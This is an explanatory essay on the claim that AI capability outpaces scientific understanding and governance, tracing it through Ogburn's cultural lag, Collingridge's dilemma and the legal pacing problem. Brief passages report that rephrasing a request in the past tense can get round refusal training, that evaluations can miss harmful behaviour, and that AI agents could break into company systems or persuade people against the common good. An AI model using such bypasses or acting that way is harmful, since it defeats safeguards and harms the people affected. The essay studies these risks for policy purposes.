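# The gap between what AI can do, what its developers understand and what institutions can govern

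## What the claim says

The claim that artificial intelligence (AI) advances faster than people can understand or govern it is among the most common descriptions of AI risk. In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist at the University of Montreal who shared the 2018 Turing Award, said that "AI capabilities are outpacing both scientific understanding and governments' ability to adapt" (United Nations, 2026). He was speaking as co-chair of a UN panel of 40 scientists and experts, which had just released its first report on AI. As a result, he said, science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities grow, either on its own or in the hands of malicious users.

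That sentence needs clarifying before anyone can check it, because its nouns are broad, its verb has more than one meaning, and people who repeat it often drop one of its parts or change their order.

### Capability, understanding and governance

Capability means what an AI system can do under stated test conditions. On GPQA Diamond, a test of doctoral-level scientific reasoning, the best models answered 36% of questions correctly in 2023 and now answer around 95%, according to the United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026). Capability is separate from how many people use a model. The panel puts the weekly users of conversational AI at over a billion, but that number could double without any model becoming more capable.

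The definition should include the test conditions because test results can be misleading. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a scientific review with over 100 expert contributors, describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that a system's scores before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky it will be in practice.

Understanding means what developers and scientists can explain, predict or reliably measure about a system's behaviour. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but researchers found that a user can sometimes get round this training by putting the request in the past tense. A developer who knew what the model had learned from the training could have foreseen the problem. Measurement can fail too. In another experiment that Bengio and colleagues describe, language models trained to sound warm and empathetic became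 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed about the same.

AI researchers mostly use "interpretability" for work that explains a model's behaviour by examining its internal workings. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) notes that the US standards agency NIST calls the study of a system's internal mechanisms "explainability" and uses "interpretability" for what the output means, given what the system was designed to do. A regulator and a researcher can therefore agree that a system must be interpretable but want different things from its developer. The researchers' definition is the relevant one for this claim.

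Governance covers the laws, regulators, standards and company rules that constrain how people build and use AI, as well as institutions' capacity to act. Company rules include frontier AI safety frameworks, in which developers state what precautions they will take once their models reach certain levels of capability. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025. Institutions' capacity is easy to overlook. In *Unchecked AI progress may pose catastrophic risks, UN panel warns*, published in The Straits Times, Reuters reported the UN panel as warning that AI was outpacing "government policy", but the sentence it quotes from Bengio is about governments' ability to adapt. A country may have an AI law but no government staff who can test a model. The UN panel's assessment is that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow the technology and adapt their rules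 to it.

### How a system can work without an explanation

Engineers can usually explain how conventional software works. A payroll program deducts the right tax because a programmer wrote the tax rules into it, and when the deduction is wrong, somebody can look for the faulty line. It may therefore seem odd that engineers could build something that works and be unable to explain how.

Developers make a modern AI model by training a neural network, which consists of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. Each strength is a number called a weight. The network receives an example, such as a passage of text with the next word hidden, and produces a guess. An algorithm compares the guess with the right answer and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After a vast number of repetitions, the guesses become good. The developers choose the data, the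 layout of the network and the measure of error, but they don't write the rules that the finished network uses to turn a question into an answer. Those rules, if they can be called rules, are spread across billions or trillions of weights.

This training procedure needs only an error that it can reduce. It neither requires nor produces an explanation of how the model works, so more data and computing power can make the model better at its task without its developers understanding it any better.

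Developers do know the training procedure exactly, and they rely on scaling laws, which are regular relationships between a model's size, its data and computing power, and its overall performance. But according to Bengio and colleagues, they cannot reliably trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. Some specific abilities also arise unexpectedly in training and are hard to predict even with full information about the setup. Developers therefore understand particular behaviours least well, although safety cases usually depend on them.

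### Three gaps and two ways of joining them

The claim involves three things, and a gap can open between any two of them. Capability can outpace understanding, as when a model passes an exam by means that nobody can reconstruct. It can also outpace governance. For example, some current rules use the amount of computing power that went into training a model to determine whether it needs extra scrutiny. Developers have since found ways to improve models by using more computing power when they answer, so a rule based only on training may not cover all the models it was meant to cover.

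The remaining gap, between understanding and governance, gets less attention. It exists when people know enough to act but institutions do not act. António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, was describing this gap when he said at the launch of the panel's report that "the science is here" and "we can no longer say we did not know" (UN News, 2026). Yet a United Nations press release also quotes him as saying that "the world cannot govern what it cannot understand", which describes a different gap, where the obstacle is missing knowledge rather than missing action. Both remarks can be true of different questions.

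Bengio's sentence puts understanding and governance side by side, both behind capability. A common variant ranks capability ahead of understanding and understanding ahead of governance. The Indian Express came close to this variant when it summarised the panel's message as AI advancing at a pace that governments were "struggling to understand, let alone regulate", although it was referring to governments' understanding and Bengio had spoken of science. Other versions are shorter, such as the headline of GZERO Media's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from the same month, which mentions only capability and governance.

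Bengio asserts that AI capability is ahead of both understanding and governance. The chain adds that understanding is ahead of governance. This does not follow from Bengio's claims, because governance could be ahead of understanding while both trail capability. Anyone who asserts the chain needs separate evidence that institutions lag behind what scientists already know.

There is some evidence that developers understand more about their models than the institutions meant to govern them. IAPP's *A view from DC*, a column from an association of privacy professionals, notes that almost every leading developer publishes detailed results on capability tests but that results on tests of responsible behaviour are patchy, and that ignorance of good practice is not the reason. This is fairly weak support, since a company can know which results it ought to publish without knowing how its models work.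 A better argument is that developers know what data they used, what safety problems came up during training and how a model did on internal tests, and they keep much of this to themselves. Bengio and colleagues conclude that policymakers would lack important information even if the scientific problems were solved.

By contrast, other evidence suggests that some rules are ahead of the science. The EU AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, gives people affected by certain automated decisions a right to a meaningful explanation of the main elements of those decisions. China's AI safety framework calls for steady improvement in developers' ability to explain a system's internal structure and reasoning. A rejected loan applicant may be satisfied with much less than a full account of a network's weights. But if lawmakers demand explanations that researchers cannot yet reliably give, then U is behind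 G on that point and the chain is false, though Bengio's sentence is unaffected.

### What "outpacing" can mean

The verb hides a further ambiguity, which a town with one school can illustrate.

- A difference in level: the town has 60 more pupils than seats.
- A difference in speed: the town gains pupils faster than it adds seats.
- A delay in time: new classrooms open three years after the families who need them arrive.

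None of these implies the others. A half-empty school can gain pupils faster than seats for years before it runs short of seats. If the town gains 20 pupils a year and always builds three years late, it will always be 60 seats short, even though pupils and seats are growing at the same speed. If pupil numbers instead double every three years, the same three-year delay leaves half the pupils without a seat, and the shortage also doubles every three years.

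Writers on AI use all of these senses, often without saying which. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) treats the gap as a level, capability minus control, and considers its rate of change separately, because a widening gap may still leave an adequate margin and one that has stopped widening may already be unsafe. Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*, an interview from February 2026, compares speeds, setting the growing usefulness of language models to hackers against defenders' ability to detect and block them. *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026) calls the delay "governance latency", the time between when a structural problem appears and when institutions can respond to it effectively.

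The school with doubling numbers is probably the closest of these pictures to what worries people about AI. One common measure of capability is the time horizon, the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. According to figures the United Nations panel cites, that length has been doubling every four to seven months on certain software tasks. If a law took two years from first draft to entry into force and the trend held throughout, the systems in use at the end would handle tasks roughly 11 to 64 times as long as those that systems could handle when drafting began. This could happen even if the legislature worked as fast as ever. It also wouldn't show that the law had failed, since a rule about liability or incident reporting may work whatever the length of the task.

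These senses of "gap" also call for different evidence. Showing a delay takes two dates, while showing a difference in speed takes repeated measurements of both things. Showing a difference in level requires a common scale for comparing, say, a test score with a regulator's competence, and it is far from obvious what that scale would be.

### A framing without a path to harm

Even if the claim is true in every sense, it does not specify what will go wrong. A neural network that plays chess better than any human has abilities that, in a sense, exceed its developers' understanding, and no government regulates how it plays, but it puts nobody in danger.

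A threat model, in security work, is a more specific account of how harm would come about: who or what acts, which weakness they exploit, and who suffers. One such account describes how an AI model could guide a novice through biological weapons work that used to need an expert. Because the account lays out steps, researchers can test it, for example by comparing how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Developers can also use it to decide where to put safeguards. In 2025 several companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out through testing that the models would give novices meaningful help of this kind.

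The gap claim is a framing that directs attention to a condition under which harm becomes more likely. Bengio and colleagues call such conditions "risk factors" and give the example of poor cybersecurity, which harms no one until an intruder exploits it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* likewise treats the gap as "a cross-cutting concept rather than a complete risk model".

Elsewhere, Bengio has described specific ways AI could cause harm. Speaking to AFP in September 2026, in The Straits Times' *‘Godfather of AI’ says humanity is ‘losing control’ of the technology*, he warned of AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) that could get through any company's security, and of systems that form a personal connection with people and persuade them to act against the common good. He identifies a means and a victim in each case, so one could check his warnings by finding out how often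 agents have broken into companies or how persuasive the systems are.

A reasonable defence of the broader claim is that it bears on many threat models at once. If scientists cannot measure a dangerous ability before release, and regulators cannot change a rule within the life of a model, every kind of harm becomes harder to prevent, including kinds nobody has thought of. That breadth also makes the claim very hard to refute, since years without a disaster would not rule out a wide gap, and a disaster could happen even with a narrow one.

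Whether the claim comes from a sociologist in 1922 or an AI company in 2026, readers need to ask what lags behind what, how anyone knows, and what remedy follows. The remedy depends heavily on what is lagging. Someone who thinks understanding is behind will want research into how models work, or will want developers to wait for it. If governments lack information that companies hold, compulsory disclosure is the obvious step, but *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that disclosure only removes secrecy and does little for an overseer that cannot understand what it receives. That overseer needs staff and expertise. If officials already know enough and have not acted, another research programme may give them a reason to keep waiting.

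## Ogburn's cultural lag, 1922

The idea that institutions trail behind technology is much older than AI. In *Social Change*, William F. Ogburn (1922) argued that the parts of a modern society change at different speeds even though they depend on one another, and he called the resulting delay "cultural lag". Ogburn, a sociology professor at Columbia University who later became president of the American Statistical Association, wanted to measure the delay as well as describe it, so he picked one case and worked out how many years the delay had lasted.

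### Material culture and adaptive culture

Ogburn used "culture" to mean everything people inherit socially rather than biologically. Material culture is the physical part, such as houses, factories, machines and manufactured goods. Adaptive culture consists of the customs, laws and institutions through which people adjust to those objects. A rule for handling a tool is wholly adaptive, but the family is only partly adaptive, because it organises work, which machines can change, and also provides affection, which has little to do with machines.

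A lag begins when material conditions change and the old rules stay in force. People can still get by under those rules, but the rules suit the new conditions less well than they suited the earlier ones, and less well than new rules would. Ogburn wrote that institutions might instead adapt before the machines arrive, but that this would take a very high degree of planning, prediction and control.

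Ogburn had several reasons for thinking that machines usually come before social change. Inventors build new devices out of existing ones, so a society with more devices can produce more inventions. He doubted that religion or the family accumulates in the same way, though he admitted he could do little more than guess. People also adopt inventions because they want comfort, speed or wealth, not to suit some change in morals or social organisation. Manufacturers took up steam power because it saved human effort, and the growth of cities and the changes in women's position came afterwards.

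Institutions can be slow to adjust for several reasons. Sometimes nobody has thought of a suitable law, or the legislature rarely meets. In Ogburn's day, most American state legislatures met only every two years. But often one class needs the change and another would have to pay for it. The delay then comes from a conflict between them, and a faster legislature wouldn't necessarily end it.

### Half a century of industrial accidents

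Ogburn's main example is American law on workplace injuries. He began with the period before machine industry, when most people worked on farms or with hand tools and serious accidents were rare. An injured person could sue for negligence, and the court had to determine who had neglected a duty and make that person pay. A man gored by a vicious bull, for instance, might recover damages. Ogburn thought this "not a bad adjustment" to the few accidents that happened.

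As industry grew, the courts developed three defences for employers, starting with an English case in 1837 and an American one in 1841. An employer did not have to pay if the injury came from an ordinary risk of the job, which the worker was held to have accepted by taking it. The employer also did not have to pay if the worker's own carelessness had contributed to the accident, or if a fellow worker's carelessness had caused it. Few claims by factory or railway workers could overcome all three defences.

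To measure the lag, Ogburn needed to know by what date machines were injuring enough people to call for a different law. Nobody had counted industrial accidents in the mid-nineteenth century, so he estimated them. The 1870 census showed about 3.5 million men in manufacturing, mining, transport and trade. He calculated a death rate of about 1 per 1,000 men in such work from 1913 figures, which gives 3,500 deaths for 1870. Figures for 1917 showed that for every death there were 30 injuries that disabled someone for four weeks or more and 100 that disabled someone for less time. Those ratios give roughly 100,000 longer disabilities and 350,000 shorter ones for 1870.

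Ogburn acknowledged that the true rate in 1870 may have been different, but he argued that even half as many accidents would have justified a new law. He also looked for a time that was clearly too early for such a law. In 1840 the United States had fewer than 3,000 miles of railway and produced less than 2 million tons of coal, compared with about 30 million tons in 1870. He concluded that the material conditions had changed between 1850 and 1870.

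In 1885 Alabama became the first state to weaken employers' old liability defences by statute, and others followed, mostly after 1900. But injured workers still did badly. Of 902 accidents that New York's labour department investigated, 44% brought the worker no compensation, not even medical expenses. In Illinois, only 53% of injured workers who received compensation got it within two years.

Ogburn counted workmen's compensation laws as the real adjustment. Under these laws, injured workers receive a payment based on their injury without having to prove in court that the employer was at fault. Maryland passed a limited version in 1902 and Montana in 1909, but courts struck both down. No state had a compensation law in force before 1910. Five had one by the beginning of 1912, 22 by 1915 and 42 by 1921. Ogburn dated the change to 1915 because by the end of that year every highly industrialised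 state except Pennsylvania and Delaware had such a law.

The rest is subtraction. From 1870 to 1915 is 45 years, and from 1850 it is 65. Ogburn called the lag "about a half-century".

He also applied the idea to forestry. Early settlers had more trees than they wanted and cleared them freely, which made sense while the population was small. In his judgement, population and industry had grown enough by around 1875 to require conservation, but Americans did not take it up seriously until about 1904, a lag of at least a quarter of a century.

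### What the measurement needs

Both examples depend on the same four things:

- two parts of society that depend on each other;
- an earlier period in which they fitted together reasonably well;
- a change in one of them that someone can date;
- a later adjustment in the other that someone can also date.

Because the answer is in years, Ogburn did not need a common scale to compare machines with laws. But each item on the list can fail, as sociologists soon pointed out. *Innovation Without the Word* (Godin, 2010), a history of Ogburn's work on technology, lists critical discussions from 1934 to 1952. The most sweeping attack is a 2023 master's thesis in sociology, Osborne's *Cultural Lag Does Not Exist*, which concludes that nobody can measure, falsify or replicate the hypothesis.

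One of Osborne's objections is that Ogburn presumed culture to be integrated, so that a change in one part must disturb the others. Ogburn hardly needed to presume this for accidents, since machines injured people and the law decided who bore the cost. He had less evidence for culture in general. He reported that the sociologist L. T. Hobhouse had tried to correlate social institutions with material culture among "simpler peoples" and had found little correlation. Hunting societies, for example, could be monogamous or polygamous. Anyone who claims a lag therefore has to show that one part of culture depends on the other in that particular case.

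The earlier period of good fit is harder to establish. Ogburn had no figures on how injured farmhands fared in 1800. He inferred that the law suited its time because accidents were few, but that shows only that the total harm was small. A man who lost an arm and couldn't prove negligence was no better off because such cases were rare. Ogburn also called the old farm family an excellent adjustment to agriculture, while conceding that there were no doubt "tyrannies" in it, and some of the wives and children might have disagreed with him.

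Ogburn's own dates raise another difficulty. The courts created the employers' defences in 1837 and 1841, just as industry was developing, so the law responded promptly to the machines, but in favour of employers. Calling the result a lag is misleading if that suggests an old rule left unchanged, because the workers were objecting to whom the new rules protected.

### Who says the law should have moved?

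Calculating the lag also requires a judgement about what is desirable. Ogburn dated its start from the time when accidents had become so numerous that compensation laws "should have been adopted", rather than from the first steam engine or the first railway death. Choosing that date requires a view about how much injury is tolerable and who ought to pay for it, as well as accident statistics. The sociologist C. Wright Mills complained in 1959 that the theory of cultural lag disguises such judgements as statements about a sequence in time.

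Ogburn's measure of the American lag in workmen's compensation depends partly on hindsight. His list of countries shows no compensation law before the 1880s, and he dates Germany's plan to 1884. If the American lag began between 1850 and 1870, 14 to 34 years of it passed before there was a law to copy. Ogburn said that ignorance of the remedy did not cause the American delay, because the German example was available. That argument holds for the years after 1884 but not for the years before. He recognised that existing rules begin to look late as soon as somebody thinks of better ones.

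The end date also depends on a choice. Statutes have exact dates, but Ogburn had to decide which ones counted as the adjustment. Choosing Alabama's 1885 reform would give a lag of 15 to 35 years. He rejected that date because the reformed liability laws still left many workers with nothing. He also had some evidence that compensation laws worked better. In a group of iron and steel plants covering about a quarter of the industry, the frequency of accidents fell by about half after 1912. But employers had other reasons to prevent accidents, such as keeping good workers, and Ogburn did not attribute the whole decline to the laws.

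Critics call this the assumption of progress, meaning that the newer arrangement is better and the part of society that has not changed ought to catch up. The assumption does little harm in the accident case, where few people would now defend the old rules, but it might do a lot in other cases. In their encyclopedia entry *Cultural Lag*, Briggle and Mitcham point out that a poor fit between two parts of a culture does not mean the slower one must change. A society could also slow down the faster one or reject the change altogether.

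Even if Ogburn was right about accidents, one case is weak evidence of how common lags are. He worked through compensation in detail but only listed other supposed lags, including the property tax, the family, diplomacy, trade unions and the Hopi habit of living on top of steep mesas. He thought research would confirm them but did not do it, and he did not count cases in which institutions had kept up. Osborne's charge of selective bias seems right. Her claim that nobody can measure a lag seems too strong for the accident case, because another researcher can repeat Ogburn's arithmetic, replace his death rate with a better one and argue for different dates. The general hypothesis is much harder to refute, because Ogburn allowed that institutions sometimes change first and that some lags are too short to matter.

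### Why the idea survived

Cultural lag remained popular from the 1920s through the 1950s despite its visible weaknesses. Stephen Alter's thesis, *Theoretical inertia in American sociology* (1988), argues that the concept lasted because it let social scientists criticise their society while making the criticism look like objective measurement. In the accident example, "the law is fifty years late" sounds like a finding, but it also contains the political claim that employers should pay for injuries.

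According to Alter, the concept lost influence when social theorists stopped taking progress for granted, though it revived briefly when atomic power arrived. This is an explanation of why people believed in cultural lag, but it does not show that lags don't exist. Osborne wrote her thesis partly because introductory sociology textbooks still include the concept, which she thinks gives it unearned authority.

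Ogburn also helped the idea of cultural lag survive by taking it into government. He directed research for President Hoover's committee on social trends, whose 1933 report recommended speeding up the changes that lagged and "slowing up the changes which occur too rapidly", as Godin records. So Ogburn did not always assume that only institutions had to adapt. In a chapter of the same report, he and a colleague estimated that a typical invention took 33 years to go from first idea to commercial readiness. He came to see that interval as useful, because it gave governments time to study an invention's likely effects and plan for them.

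### Ogburn's defence

In 1957, Ogburn was still defending the concept against critics, some of whom had treated "lag" as just a new label. Brinkman and Brinkman (1997), who review the arguments on both sides in *Cultural lag*, quote his answer that "since it is a concept of a relationship, it is a theory". He meant that anyone who claims a lag is claiming that two things depend on each other, that one has changed before or more than the other, and that they fit less well as a result, and any of these claims could be false.

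By then Ogburn had also broadened the definition to cover a lag between any two correlated parts of culture, whichever changed first. Briggle and Mitcham note that he cited India in the early years of Buddhism as a case where religion had driven the other changes. According to Godin, he answered the charge of technological determinism, the view that technology alone shapes society, by saying that he was tracing one important cause among several and that people had a relative freedom of choice.

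These replies deal with the complaint that Ogburn treated machines as the cause of everything, but they leave his theory predicting much less. The 1922 version predicted that machines would usually change first in modern societies, while the replies allow either part to lead. Brinkman and Brinkman quote a critic who says that a theory with lags in it can fit "virtually any configuration". Ogburn's defence therefore works best for individual cases in which somebody has supplied the dates and the evidence of a worse fit.

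### What a claim about AI would have to show

The same requirements apply to the claim that governance lags behind AI, and to the pacing problem, later writers' version of the idea for technology and law. "Governance" and "capability" are too broad to date, so the claim needs a particular rule and a particular development. Rules that single out models by their training computation are a promising example. If they once covered the most capable models and no longer do, there was an earlier fit and a change that someone could date. Many other complaints about AI concern areas that never had a rule. The shortage of rules there may be serious, but it isn't a lag in Ogburn's sense because there was no earlier fit.

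The legal adjustment has usually also not happened yet. Ogburn wrote after the workers' compensation laws had passed, so he could measure the lag by subtracting one date from another. If a law has not passed, a researcher can give only a minimum lag, and even that depends on when the law should have come and who judges that. Anyone who claims a lag should also explain why the law has to change rather than the technology, and look for cases where institutions adapted on time.

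Ogburn offers no precedent for the claim that understanding lags behind capability. His later work put scientific discovery first, before the technology and its social effects. Developers of large neural networks have never had a full account of how their models work, so there is no earlier period when understanding matched capability to measure a lag from. The half-century lag he described is evidence about law and machines, so the claim about understanding AI needs separate evidence.

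## The pacing problem in technology law

The factory workers Ogburn described knew what was injuring them but still waited decades for a better law. David Collingridge, a British scholar at the University of Aston, studied an earlier stage, when nobody yet knows what harm a technology will do. In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), he explained why even a well-functioning government might act too late. Legal scholars have since added that technology changes faster than the legal means of overseeing it, a claim called the pacing problem.

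### Collingridge's dilemma

Collingridge described a problem of information and a problem of power. Early in a technology's life, few people use it and its design is still changing. Its harmful effects depend on how many people use it and what they build around it, so nobody can know enough about them to justify controlling it. Later the effects become visible, but by then companies have invested in the technology, customers rely on it, and both will resist change. Genus and Stirling's *Collingridge and the dilemma of control* quotes him as writing that by this stage "control has become costly and slow".

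Governments could manage either problem alone, by acting early if they had the information or by waiting for it if the technology stayed easy to change. Together the problems create a dilemma because people learn about a technology mainly by using it widely, and wide use also makes it hard to change.

Collingridge's study of energy planning shows how this can happen. Planners had to forecast electricity demand years ahead because large power stations take a long time to build. They thought a shortage would cost much more than a surplus, so they made high forecasts and built enough capacity to meet them. Consumers then adjusted to the extra supply by using more electricity, which seemed to prove the planners right. Collingridge called this the "hedging circle".

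If the planners had wanted to find out whether large power stations were a mistake, a few small trials would have left them free to change course but told them little about the costs and faults of a national system. Building the whole system would have given them that information, but only after they had spent the money and households and factories had come to depend on the supply. Even then the information would have been misleading, because building the system would have created some of the demand they were measuring.

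### Keeping decisions correctable

Collingridge wanted decisions that people could correct, meaning that they would discover a mistake soon and could fix it cheaply. He did not conclude that governments should forbid a technology until they understood it. Genus and Stirling explain that he called the cost of fixing a mistake the "control cost". If nobody knows that cost in advance, he advised choosing options with low fixed costs, because less money is lost if the choice is wrong. For example, a system of many small generators is easier to correct than a few huge power stations, since the operator can close or replace one generator without endangering the whole supply.

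This flexibility can mean higher running costs, since large units are often cheaper to run once built, but Collingridge accepted the trade-off. He treated long construction times, large units, high capital spending and dependence on special infrastructure as warning signs, and he found them in nuclear power, prefabricated tower blocks, large irrigation schemes and the US space shuttle. He also thought that competition between companies or countries made mistakes harder to correct, because rivals try to get ahead on one path and stop looking at alternatives.

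How much control a developer keeps over an AI model after release depends partly on how it releases the model. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can withdraw it or change its safeguards, but one that publishes the weights cannot recall the copies other people have downloaded. Even a model on the developer's servers becomes harder to withdraw once customers have built businesses on it.

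Experience since 1980 suggests that the dilemma is real but less of an obstacle than it sounds. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law review article about environmental and safety regulation, points out that a new technology often does harm in a familiar way. A new kind of engine still emits pollutants that chemists can already measure, so regulators do not start from ignorance. Regulators often act late. Millions of dirty cars were on the road before anyone began to clean them up, though regulators did eventually catch up.

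Collingridge thought nuclear power showed his dilemma most clearly, yet it has killed far fewer people than its critics expected. Engineers could build in several layers of protection, and there were few sites to supervise. The article attributes roughly 35 early deaths and about 4,000 projected cancer deaths to the 1986 Chernobyl disaster. It attributes 13,200 deaths in the United States in 2010 alone to coal-fired power.

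According to the same article, control is harder when the cause of harm is newly identified, when the risk depends on how people respond to an invention, or when a technology's capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. General-purpose AI seems to meet all three conditions, although pollution from a data centre's power supply is a much more familiar problem. Catching up late also works only if people can still repair the damage. International scientific reports on AI describe a problem closely related to Collingridge's, which they call the evidence dilemma.

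### Marchant's two speeds

Collingridge's dilemma would exist even if legislatures worked quickly. Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, argued that they are slow and getting slower while technology accelerates. He made this argument in a chapter of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight* (2011), which he edited with Braden Allenby and Joseph Herkert. In his view, the mismatch leaves some obsolete rules in force and some problems without meaningful oversight.

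Marchant used Moore's Law, the steady exponential growth in computing power, to show that technology was accelerating. He found similar growth in DNA sequencing and in the detail of brain scans, and rapid growth in internet connections and nanotechnology patents. These figures are good evidence that technical performance was rising fast, but much weaker evidence of how often the law needs to change, because a chip that is twice as fast may raise no new legal question.

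For the law, he instead gave reasons why each of the main legal institutions had slowed down. Legislatures are often gridlocked. Regulatory agencies suffer from "ossification", meaning that required analyses and the risk of lawsuits have made writing rules slow and difficult. For the courts, he offered a case he hoped was trivial, in which opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it in case it destroyed the Earth. The court refused to delay the experiment, and a spokesperson said that a full decision could take several years.

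That case shows that one court was slow, but a researcher would need to time similar laws, rules or cases in different decades to show that the law had slowed down. Scholars of American agencies disagree about how far rulemaking has ossified. Marchant's argument does not depend entirely on a slowdown, since the gap can also widen if technology accelerates while the law keeps the same pace.

His example of an obsolete rule comes from American air pollution law. Congress tied the duties of polluted areas to a particular ozone standard and made no allowance for a new one, although the same statute required the Environmental Protection Agency to update the standard periodically. Once the standard changed, enforcing the duties as written would have been absurd. But this was a drafting mistake more than a failure to keep pace, because a careful reader of the whole statute could have foreseen the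 problem.

If the gap comes from two speeds, there are two ways to close it: slow the technology down or speed the law up. Marchant's proposals concentrate on the law. They include:

- sunset clauses, which make a law expire on a set date unless the legislature renews it;
- compulsory reviews of regulatory programmes at regular intervals;
- faster procedures for writing agency rules;
- specialist courts, and independent institutions that each follow one issue;
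- principles-based regulation, which states the result that companies must achieve and lets them decide how;
- self-regulation, or regulation in cooperation with companies.

Other chapters of the book describe the limits of these tools. Legislatures often renew expiring laws without reviewing them carefully. Broad principles can become detailed rules over time. Direct final rulemaking lets an American agency skip the usual public comment, but the agency must withdraw the rule if anyone objects, so it mainly suits minor changes. It would rarely help with AI, because companies and their critics disagree about most rules that matter. Ogburn had found the same obstacle in accident law.

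### Four meanings of "lagging"

Lyria Bennett Moses, a law professor at the University of New South Wales, had already asked what people mean when they say that law has fallen behind. In an early article, *Adapting the Law to Technological Change*, she pointed out that most inventions raise no new legal problem. Killing someone is murder whether the killer uses bare hands or a newly invented device. In *Recurring Dilemmas* (2007), she recalled the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes's story of a Vermont justice of the peace who thought he could not decide a case about a butter churn because there was no law of churns.

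An invention is more likely to cause legal trouble when it lets people do something they could not do before. Bennett Moses identified four problems that can follow.

Sometimes a government needs a new rule. Railways, for example, brought new physical dangers, and legislatures had to decide what to do about them. Similarly, a novice might use an AI model to help make a biological weapon. Laws against such weapons already apply to the novice, but if a legislature also wanted developers to test models for this danger before release, it would have to create that duty.

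A different problem is uncertainty about how an old rule applies. Until doctors developed in vitro fertilisation, the woman who gave birth to a child was also its genetic mother, so a law that gave rights to the "mother" was clear. Afterwards, the word could refer to two women. Bennett Moses saw a similar ambiguity in the word "author" for computer-generated works. If someone types a description and an AI model produces a picture, the author might be that person, the model's developer or nobody. A faster legislature could not have prevented this uncertainty, because legislators had no reason to consider the question when they wrote the original copyright law.

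Existing rules can also cover too much or too little. US disability law protected workers against discrimination because of a present disability, but probably not because a genetic test showed that they might become ill later. Even a clear privacy law could leave a similar gap if it protected only medical records. An AI model might infer from a woman's shopping that she is ill, and a company could use that prediction without opening her records, which would defeat the law's purpose.

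Finally, a rule may be obsolete because the reason for it has gone. California law in 1872 presumed that a husband was the father of his wife's child if the couple lived together and he was not impotent. That made some sense before blood and DNA tests could exclude him. American courts have a practice of accepting a recording as genuine if a witness recognises the speaker's voice. This assumes that a familiar voice is hard to fake, and AI voice cloning has weakened that assumption.

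Bennett Moses also discussed the employers' defences that Ogburn had used as his main example, but explained their failure differently. Judges had reasoned that workers were well placed to prevent accidents and would stay careful if they bore the cost. But once better brakes and automatic couplers were available, the railway companies could do more for safety than their workers. In 1890 only 16,287 of 94,787 new freight cars had train brakes, and the companies had little legal incentive to fit more. Congress made safety equipment compulsory in 1893, and a company that did not use it could no longer argue that its workers had accepted the risk. Ogburn dated the start of the lag from the number of accidents, but on Bennett Moses's account the date that matters is when safety devices made the companies better able than workers to prevent accidents.

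Slowness does not explain all of these problems, and a quick response can create new ones. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to compensate copyright owners for digital copying, which then meant digital tape. Because Congress wrote the Act for tape, it did not cover most of the copying that people later did over the internet, and passing it sooner would not have changed that.

Lawmakers often try to avoid this by writing "technology-neutral" laws, which do not mention any particular device. Bennett Moses used car brakes to show the limits of this approach. A law that requires anti-lock brakes excludes other brakes that work just as well, so a legislature might set a maximum stopping distance instead. But that would exclude an imaginary car with poor brakes that bounced harmlessly off anything it hit. A law that required everyone to preserve human life would never go out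 of date, but manufacturers could not work out from it what to build.

She proposed relying on institutions as well as wording. The legislature sets a fairly general goal and lets an expert agency update the details, while judges interpret rules according to their purpose and law reform bodies look for rules that no longer fit. For AI, this might mean letting an agency change a threshold for training computation without waiting for a new statute. But in 2024 the Supreme Court overruled the Chevron doctrine, under which courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute, so American agencies have lost one of the advantages she described.

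### The charge of technological determinism

Describing law and technology as being in a race implies that they are separate and that each has its own speed. Bennett Moses warned that this treats both as being at some measurable stage of progress. A broader criticism is that the pacing problem depends on technological determinism. In *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018), Adam Thierer, then a policy researcher at George Mason University's Mercatus Center, quotes the scholar Sally Wyatt's definition of determinism as the belief that technology develops outside society, following its own logic, and that technical change then causes social change. If this were true, the law could only react to technical change.

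There is plenty of evidence that technology does not develop by itself. Governments subsidised railways and high-performance computing, and American military research helped to create the internet. The 1893 railway law made companies install safety equipment that many had not bought voluntarily. The effects of a technology also depend on how people use it. A film studio and a fraudster could use the same voice-cloning program, but their uses would raise very different legal questions. In *Technological "Disruption" of the Law's Imagined Scene*, Kaminski (2022) writes that it is "really, the social use of technology" that can change the setting people imagine when they discuss policy.

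Some readers similarly criticized Collingridge for separating technology too sharply from society. According to Genus and Stirling, he replied that the story of technology obviously includes its social and institutional side. His energy example supports this reply, since the planners' forecasts and the consumers' habits were as much a part of the problem as the power stations.

The charge of determinism applies more to the race metaphor than to Marchant's argument. He treats slowing a technology as an option, which implies that people have some control over it. The book he edited includes a chapter in which Deborah Johnson argues that people negotiate what a technology becomes, so thinking about its ethics early can influence its design. Thierer notes that many scholars describe technology as inevitable when they explain the problem and as a social choice when they propose a solution. He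 prefers "soft" determinism, the view that technology drives social change but also responds to social pressure.

The pacing problem does not disappear if determinism is false, because people can influence a technology and still write laws about it too slowly. But there are then more possible remedies. A government that pays for AI research or buys AI systems can attach conditions to its money, perhaps sooner than it can pass a statute.

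### The argument for light rules

Some writers accept that the law is slow but draw the opposite conclusion from Marchant's. Larry Downes wrote in 2009 that "technology changes exponentially, but social, economic, and legal systems change incrementally", and he mostly welcomed the difference. Thierer says Downes sees the pacing problem as more like a "pacing benefit".

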